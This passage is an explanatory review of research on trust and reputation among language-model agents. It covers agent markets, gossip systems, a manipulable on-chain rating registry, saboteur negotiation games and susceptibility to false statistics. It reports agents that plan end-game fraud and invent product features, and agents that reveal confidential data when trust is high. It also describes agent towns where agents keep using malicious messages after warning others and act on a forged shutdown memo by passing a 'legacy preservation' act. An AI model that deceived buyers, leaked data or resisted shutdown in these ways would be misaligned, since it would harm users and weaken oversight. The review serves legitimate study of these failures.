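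*Reputational Cheap Talk* (2006), by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, studies experts who want to appear well informed. Suppose 90% of packages are safe. An expert is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and doesn't know which. Skilled experts are right 90% of the time, and unskilled ones half the time. The expert's inspection suggests that a package is malicious. Because malicious packages are rare, the chance that this one is malicious is only 21%. A receiver that takes the report at face value, and later learns the truth, will raise its estimate that the expert is skilled from 50% to 64% if the report was right, and lower it to 17% if it was wrong. To appear skilled, the expert therefore does best to say "safe".

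This effect undermines an accuracy score, because experts can raise their scores by following the prior odds, and experts who do this will agree with each other whatever they have seen. A proper scoring rule would avoid the dilemma, because the expert would then do best by reporting a 21% chance of malware.

### Reputation among language-model agents

Language models seem to plan ahead in the way Sobel's enemy does. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* simulated a market in which GPT-4o agents ran the shops. Every seller's answers about its plans showed an intention to cheat at the end, when ratings would no longer matter, and about 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. For comparison, the study cites a 44% rise in negative feedback about human eBay sellers shortly before they leave.

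Asking sellers about such schemes may have suggested the idea to them. Low-quality goods peaked in the opening round, before any ratings were visible, and then stayed much lower, so the plans did not lead to an obvious rise in cheating at the end. When sellers could also post a deposit that a cheated buyer could claim, fraudulent sales fell from about 46 to 14 per run. But in other runs, where sellers could talk to each other and the researchers put them under financial pressure, ratings alone kept fraudulent sales to about 7 to 10. The benefit of deposits therefore depends a good deal on the set-up.

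Losing reputation may not make a language model more honest. In Yang and colleagues' market, four models under competitive pressure invented 63% to 80% of the product features they added to their listings, despite an instruction to be honest. Reputation penalties protected buyers by reducing dishonest sellers' sales, but on their own they barely changed what those sellers wrote. The sellers changed only when a program followed each fall in reputation with a note asking them to reconsider what they had just done. When the note stayed in memory, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for two open-weight models, and by 17 and 34 points for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models may connect the penalty to their conduct without the note. If they don't, the platform has to rely on sellers' owners to add it.

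Other experiments test whether reputation makes agents cooperate. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a reputation system for groups of 20 GPT-4o mini agents. Each agent described the others in writing, scored them from −1 to 1, could gossip about them, and chose whom to keep dealing with. In an investment game where agents could break their agreements, the cooperation rate was 98% with RepuNet and 17% without it. Removing only the gossip lowered the rate to 96%, while removing only the reputations lowered it to 26%.

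In another of the RepuNet games, about 90% of gossip was positive. Most of that praise may have been deserved, since 85% of the agents in that game were cooperating. But if models praise others regardless of merit, a receiver should give more weight to their complaints than to their praise.

The RepuNet groups included some agents that cared about the common good from the start. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) removes this advantage by using only self-interested agents, which exchange gossip in ordinary language. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), gossip could still sustain cooperation if agents read it before deciding how to act.

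*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) reports less encouraging results for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a scale from 0 (everyone acts selfishly) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 without any mechanism to encourage cooperation. Showing each agent its new partner's recent actions raised the average to 0.32. Adding the history of the partner's earlier partners, which in theory helps agents tell justified punishment from selfishness, gave only 0.23. The average was 0.59 with repeated play against the same partner and 0.80 with binding contracts.

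The models in *CoopEval* cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so a good reputation brought little benefit. The results may differ from RepuNet's because RepuNet's agents could drop bad partners, whereas *CoopEval* assigned partners at random and told every agent to maximise its own points. *CoopEval*'s records of past actions were also always accurate, so it did not test the effect of false ratings.

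### Ratings in a live registry

ERC-8004, the draft Ethereum standard for registering and rating agents, lets anyone leave a rating. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined every ERC-8004 registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
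| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of leaving a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders, and *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites another study that found many registrations but little real activity. The ratings lack supporting documentation, and on Base only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment agents there normally use.

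The figures for fake reviewers are less certain. The researchers flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from the same source, but unrelated customers of one exchange could also share a source. The largest groups, though, gave long lists of agents the same scores with the same labels, which looks automated.

The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another wallet. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating and summarises the ratings as a plain average. One rating of about −155,000 would cut the score of the most-rated agent, which has 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, to zero. Even if the registry capped ratings at 100, one more rating of 100 would lift the typical agent's score above 90. The standard's designers expected other services to filter the ratings, but such filters are not yet widely used. Little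 money has been at stake so far, with median payments of about $0.70 per agent on Base, so the registry has not yet faced attackers with much to gain.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends using medians, limiting the influence of wallets that share a source of funds, and requiring proof of payment with each rating. Proof of payment would offer limited protection, because an owner can pay its own agent from another wallet and lose only the transaction fee.

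*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem by rating a provider through chains of payments that start from the receiver's own trusted network. Fake customers that pay only each other aren't connected to that network, so they add nothing to the rating. The researchers tested this method on 66 million payments between agents and simulated attacks on 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost attackers about 20% of what those buyers spent in total, and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method that relies on similarities between buyers. However, an honest newcomer with no link to the receiver's network also gets no rating until it wins a customer that the network already trusts. The payments in the data averaged only nine cents, so a genuine record built from them is a poor guide to high-stakes dealings.

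## Do AI agents act on the trust they form?

A receiver can judge a sender correctly and still not act on that judgement. For example, it might conclude that the publisher's agent is probably lying about a package, but install the package anyway because the agent's message is persuasive. Designers who want trust to depend on a sender's honesty, accuracy or both usually assume that receivers will act on good estimates of these qualities.

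Language models often don't act on the trust they form. Robinson's agents recognised malicious advice when asked to rate it, but otherwise followed much of it. Models playing Werewolf moved towards accusations by players they distrusted.

### Finding a saboteur

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, studied this question with a series of negotiation games called TASMAN. In each game, five agents represent parties such as a delivery company, a transport department and a privacy group. They negotiate over five issues with four options each. Every agent privately scores the possible deals out of 100 and has a minimum score below which it is better off with no deal. The agents take turns proposing deals, and a deal passes if four of the five accept it. If none passes within 15 rounds, the game ends with no deal.

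One agent was a saboteur whose secret goal was for the talks to fail. Because one rejection did not block a deal, the four honest agents could pass a deal without the saboteur. Every game had seven to ten possible deals that met all four honest agents' minimums, but one or two of those agents were hard bargainers, instructed to hold out for more than their minimum.

The same five agents played 20 games in a row. They carried nothing from one game to the next except a private trust score for each of the others, which ran from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. The researchers compared three ways of updating it. With beta counts, the model counted good and bad observations of each agent, and a program turned the counts into a score with the beta rule, discounting old evidence by a tenth after every game. With a rubric, the model rated each agent on five set measures, such as how often its rejection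 sank a deal. In the third version, the model chose its own criteria. The last two methods updated the score by the formula

new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × rating for the latest game.

An agent that earned a rating of 0.1 in each of its first three games would fall from 0.5 to 0.24.

All three methods worked. In the games with two hard bargainers, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. Beta counts were the most dependable. The other two methods did very well with one model but less well with the second.

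The table shows how often the games ended in a deal. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for agents that saw only their scores and a short definition of them. The second is for agents that also received guidance on how to use the scores.

| Games ending in a deal (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hard bargainer | Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer |
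|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 45.5 |
| Beta counts | 53.0 → 50.5 | 45.5 → 50.5 | 45.0 → 46.0 | 35.5 → 68.5 |
| Rubric | 48.5 → 45.0 | 41.0 → 52.0 | 43.0 → 42.5 | 37.0 → 58.0 |
| Model's own criteria | 47.0 → 47.0 | 46.5 → 53.5 | 48.5 → 52.5 | 45.0 → 68.5 |
| Random scores, with guidance | 46.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 | 55.5 |

Most of these figures are uncertain by 5 to 10 points either way. Scores alone never raised the agreement rate significantly. With guidance, Grok always reached more deals than with no scores, by up to 23 points. Gemini formed the most accurate scores but gained less from them, and guidance made little difference.

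Some of Grok's 23 points may have come from the guidance rather than the scores, since guidance with random scores raised its agreement rate by 10 points in the games with one hard bargainer. That increase could be chance, and real scores based on the model's own criteria raised the rate by another 13 points. But besides telling agents to consider their scores, the guidance contained most of the strategy needed to win: a distrusted agent's vote might already be lost, and waiting for that agent to agree might be worse than settling with the others.

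### The trust–agreement gap

Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of a model's trust scores the trust–agreement gap:

gap = highest agreement rate the model could reach with these scores − rate it actually reaches.

Nobody can calculate the highest possible rate, because that would mean trying every instruction. But if an instruction raises the rate with the same scores, the gap is at least as large as that improvement. The researchers took the scores that Grok agents had formed without guidance and gave them to Grok agents that had guidance. With beta counts and one hard bargainer, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0%, so the gap was at least 30.5 points. Better use of the same scores would have led to agreement in nearly half of the failed games. With two hard bargainers, the improvement was only 3.5 to 8 points and could be due to chance.

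More accurate scores helped much less. When Grok agents also formed their scores under guidance, they performed about as well as they had with the replayed scores. In another test, starting every score at 0.1 instead of 0.9 made Grok agents 14 points more likely to identify the saboteur but had no clear effect on how often they reached a deal.

In the games with two hard bargainers, about 90% of Gemini's failures and up to 48% of Grok's were near misses, in which an honest agent proposed a deal that met all four minimums but one hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected it. The agents' private reasoning suggests why these deals failed. That hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it noticed in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. An agent has to infer this itself, because a trust score doesn't include it.

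Both models are fairly old. The researchers focused on them partly because DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a deal in 94.5% of games without any trust scores, which left little room for improvement. The gap may therefore be smaller in stronger models, at least in a game like this one.

### Sabotage or hard bargaining

An agent that rejects a reasonable deal may be a saboteur, or it may honestly want more. Without trust scores, Grok's hard bargainers rejected 81% of the proposals that met their own minimum. Even if a saboteur rejected every such proposal, a rejection would be only about 1.2 times (1 / 0.81) as likely to come from a given saboteur as from a given hard bargainer.

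Inconsistency is better evidence against an agent than firmness or rejections alone, so the instructions for beta counts told agents not to penalize those by themselves, but to count it as bad if an agent rejected an offer that met its own stated conditions. The saboteur was careful and rarely did this. Its score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, about where a stranger starts, while honest agents rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. After a dozen games, a score of 0.5 is a bad sign, but an agent that reads it as "no evidence either way" will miss that.

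The rubric counts rejections more directly, and Gemini agents using it often distrusted the wrong agents. Of the proposals they voted on from agents they distrusted, fewer than a third came from the saboteur, and most came from honest agents who bargained hard.

These scores mainly measure honesty, mixed with some benevolence. TASMAN tells agents that a high score means a party has negotiated reliably and in good faith, voted in line with what it said, and made proposals that accommodate others. When agents chose their own criteria, they gave about three quarters of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise. An agent that was sincerely wrong about a project's costs could keep an excellent score, so the experiment can't show whether agents would make better use of accuracy estimates.

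### Noticing a false statistic and using it anyway

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, came closer to testing accuracy by examining whether models check the evidence a source offers. A model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave figures for a quantity such as customer retention, then made its own estimate. One source disagreed with the others and sometimes supported its figure with an impossible statistic. In one example, it put retention at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide. The sample in that example was 2,400, which would give an interval about 4 points wide.

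The researchers measured the dissenter's influence as

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's figure − average of the others),

which is 0 if the model ignores the dissenter and 1 if it adopts the dissenter's figure. In that example, the other sources averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the interval was suspiciously narrow, and then estimated 52% to 55%, which gives the dissenter an influence of between 0.82 and 0.91.

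Pradhan and Goley tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. When asked to review the statistics in the claim alone, the models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the five models with readable reasoning questioned the interval in only 12% to 29% of cases. When they questioned it, they still endorsed the source between about half and three quarters of the time. Averaged over three subjects, adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of methods increased a source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

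This happens mostly because agents don't form a judgement when they need one, rather than because they fail to act on it. Tests on two open models support this reading. Probes of each model's activations could tell valid statistics from impossible ones when the claim stood alone, but did little better than guessing when the claim was part of the chat.

Even in isolation, the models also criticised every valid claim, so the 95% is how often they named the specific flaw. They mostly missed a subtler flaw, a significance level lower than the test could produce.

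Telling the models to think critically changed almost nothing. A checklist naming the exact flaws to look for had more effect. Pradhan and Goley conclude that it produced only blanket scepticism, but their figures are a little more encouraging, because the checklist widened the gap between the influence of valid and impossible statistics for all six models. With Opus 4.5, it cut the influence of impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28 and that of valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. Some models still gave valid evidence considerably less weight with the checklist, and a receiver will rarely know in advance which flaw to list.

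### Better judgement or more suspicion

A remedy that makes an agent reject more bad messages may have made it better at telling bad messages from good ones, or only more likely to reject any message. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate the two effects with signal detection theory, a method of analysing yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. They found questions that a model consistently answered correctly and others that it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then disagreed with the model, pushing it towards a wrong answer on the questions it had got right and towards the right answer on those it had got wrong.

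Let H be the share of right corrections that the model accepts, and F the share of wrong ones. Then

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance to give way: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 10% into −1.28.

Suppose an agent accepts 90% of right corrections and 50% of wrong ones, and after a warning it accepts 50% of right corrections and 10% of wrong ones. Its d′ stays at 1.28, while its c rises from −0.64 to 0.64. The agent now accepts fewer corrections of both kinds, but is no better at telling right corrections from wrong ones. The warning would look like a great success to anyone who counted only the wrong corrections.

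Of the seven models tested, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro were best at distinguishing when the user was right from when the user was wrong, with a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models stayed below 0.9 and gave way too easily. Llama 3.3 70B gave way in at least 96% of conversations whether the user was right or wrong. It therefore corrected nearly all of its mistakes, and would look good in a test that covered only cases where the user was right.

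The most damaging kind of pressure was a reference the model couldn't look up. Correct users cited real textbooks and incorrect ones cited invented textbooks, so a model that recognised the real titles could have used them as a clue. Instead, citations lowered d′ for four models and made five more prone to give way. More forceful wording had little effect on most models, though it made the two GPT-6 models give way less often.

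Basta and colleagues also tried instructing models to treat a user's unsupported claim as a reason to re-check an answer, and to change the answer only if the re-check or a checkable fact supported the change. When users claimed authority, the instruction cut Llama's acceptance of wrong corrections from 97% to 11%, but also cut its acceptance of right ones from 99% to 38%. Llama got better at telling right corrections from wrong ones in some conditions, partly because a model that accepts every correction cannot get worse at this. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to change its answers but no better at telling right corrections from wrong ones.

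The pressure came from users, and models may defer to users more than to other agents. The right and wrong corrections also concerned different questions, so d′ partly reflects which questions are hard for each model. But the same two measures would suit tests of messages between agents, since those tests usually report only how often an attack succeeds.

### Saying one thing and doing another

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, found that asking an agent how much it trusts a sender is a poor way to predict how the agent will act. They tried to build trust between two copies of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3 through small talk, scripted friendly conversations, or instructions describing an existing relationship. They then measured trust with an 18-question survey that psychologists designed for couples, games in which one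 agent invests money with the other, and attempts to change the agent's mind on contentious questions.

Three rounds of small talk made the agents easier to persuade. On yes-or-no questions such as whether the moon has an atmosphere, it raised the share of changed answers by about 16 to 18 percentage points, even though the persuasive message was the same each time. The small talk contained practically no evidence of honesty or accuracy, so the trust it produced was unfounded.

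The methods that raised stated trust most did not increase trusting behaviour most. Across 24 variations, Buyl and colleagues found a correlation of −0.54 between stated faith in the other agent and the share of $1,000 invested with it. Correlations between survey scores and persuasion ranged from −0.34 to 0.13, which could be chance with only 24 variations. The evidence that stated trust fails to predict behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence that it predicts the opposite. The correlations compare ways of building trust, averaged over three models that are now old, so they don't show what happens within a single conversation. They are still a good reason to measure trust by how far a message moves an agent's decision.

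Trust can also affect decisions that it shouldn't. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) set one agent's trust in another at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and recorded 1,488 chains of interaction. The trusting agent held confidential data, and the other needed a little of it, such as a team's total payroll. The researchers counted how often the first agent revealed more than the task required, for example each employee's salary.

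| Share of interactions revealing too much | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

These agents' strong apparent response to trust was partly built in, because the set-up linked the trust level to how strictly an agent refused requests and how much detail it gave. Xu and colleagues also report that higher trust made tasks succeed more often, but the success rates they give for Llama are the same as its rates of revealing too much. The study is therefore much better evidence that trust leads agents to reveal too much than that it helps them complete tasks.

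Permission to see data, like authority to give instructions, is separate from honesty and accuracy. Xu's team tried splitting the data among several agents and, separately, adding a guardian agent to check replies before they went out. At the highest trust level, splitting the data cut Llama's exposure rate from 71% to 38%, and the guardian cut it to 36%. At the lowest trust level, splitting the data raised the rate from 5% to 15%, which the team attributes to extra messages that its strict measure counted as exposure.

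### Warning others, then carrying on

An experiment reported in October 2026 followed agents for much longer. According to Inc. Russia, the American company Emergence AI ran eight virtual towns with ten agents each. Seven towns each used a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth used a mixture. Most ran for 16 days, but the Grok 4.3 town died out on the fourth day when its agents ran out of energy.

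Between the fourth and seventh days, the researchers sent the agents malicious messages. The first came from an unknown sender and contained a link, the next appeared to come from a fellow resident, and the last had the harmful instructions in the text itself. In all seven surviving towns, agents recognised the threat and warned others. Some then kept interacting with the material, and a few saved it to long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried the malicious link again about 46 hours after the attack had ended. As Techno-Science points out, someone checking right after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over.

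On the tenth day, every agent saw a forged memo from the town's administrator warning of a law that would shut down advanced AI systems, including their own world. No town checked the memo before agents began to act on it. The Gemini town passed a "legacy preservation" act within 78 minutes. Some DeepSeek agents investigated and published a correction after two hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude agents took two days to refute it publicly.

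The malicious links fit the pattern in TASMAN, because agents had judged correctly but didn't stick to their judgement. The memo differs because the agents seem not to have assessed it until after they had acted. Each model had only one town, and the researchers designed the towns to expose weaknesses, so the differences between models may be chance. The saved instructions still reveal a problem that short experiments miss. An agent that stores a claim without its warning may later treat the claim as its own knowledge.

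### Turning an estimate into a decision

Explicit instructions are the easiest remedy to apply. They seem to work better when they specify what an agent should do with an estimate, as TASMAN's guidance did, than when they only urge caution. Their effect also depends on the model. In its decisive rejections, Gemini ignored or set aside its trust scores 74% to 94% of the time, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok. An instruction also has to cover the situation the agent faces. TASMAN's guidance, for example, would not help an agent decide whether to install a package.

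The receiver can instead assess a sender or a claim before it reads the persuasive material, as Epistemic Context Learning and the vigilance harness do. Pradhan and Goley's results suggest why this helps, since models caught the impossible interval when they saw it alone. But the assessment also has to affect the final decision. If it is just one more remark in a long prompt, the model may endorse the source anyway, as Sonnet did. A specific flaw or a number is also more useful than general criticism, because the models criticised valid claims too.

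A program outside the model can make sure that a trust score affects the decision, but it has to control the decision as well as calculate the score. TASMAN's program calculated the beta-count scores but left the voting to the model. In the games with one hard bargainer, Grok agents given these scores without guidance reached a deal less often than agents with no scores (35.5% against 45.5%).

For the software package, the model would only classify each message as "safe" or "unsafe". The program would then add up the senders' logarithmic weights, which a persuasive message can't increase, and compare the total with a threshold set by the stakes. With even starting odds and the same nine-to-one stakes as before, the threshold is ln 9, or 2.20, so one endorsement with a ratio of 4 (1.39) isn't enough, but two independent ones (2.77) are.

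Basta's team has some evidence that models under pressure follow firm rules more reliably than they stick to their own judgement. In a second study, the same seven models worked as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of them never broke the rule in 960 conversations each and still carried out at least 98% of verified requests. One of the five was Llama, which had given up nearly all of its correct answers under pressure. Of the other two, Ministral 3B made unauthorised changes in 58 of 672 conversations, mostly when users claimed authority. A designer could prevent such changes by having the tool itself reject unverified requests.

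The drawback is that a program will follow a bad estimate as closely as a good one, as Gemini 3 Flash did when Zhou and colleagues swapped its peers' roles. An agent that partly ignores its estimates has some protection against this. A program also can't easily make decisions like those in TASMAN, where the value of accepting a deal depends on what else the others might agree to. For those decisions, the designer still has to rely on instructions to the agent, and the only way to know whether they work is to change the trust scores and see whether the agent's votes change.
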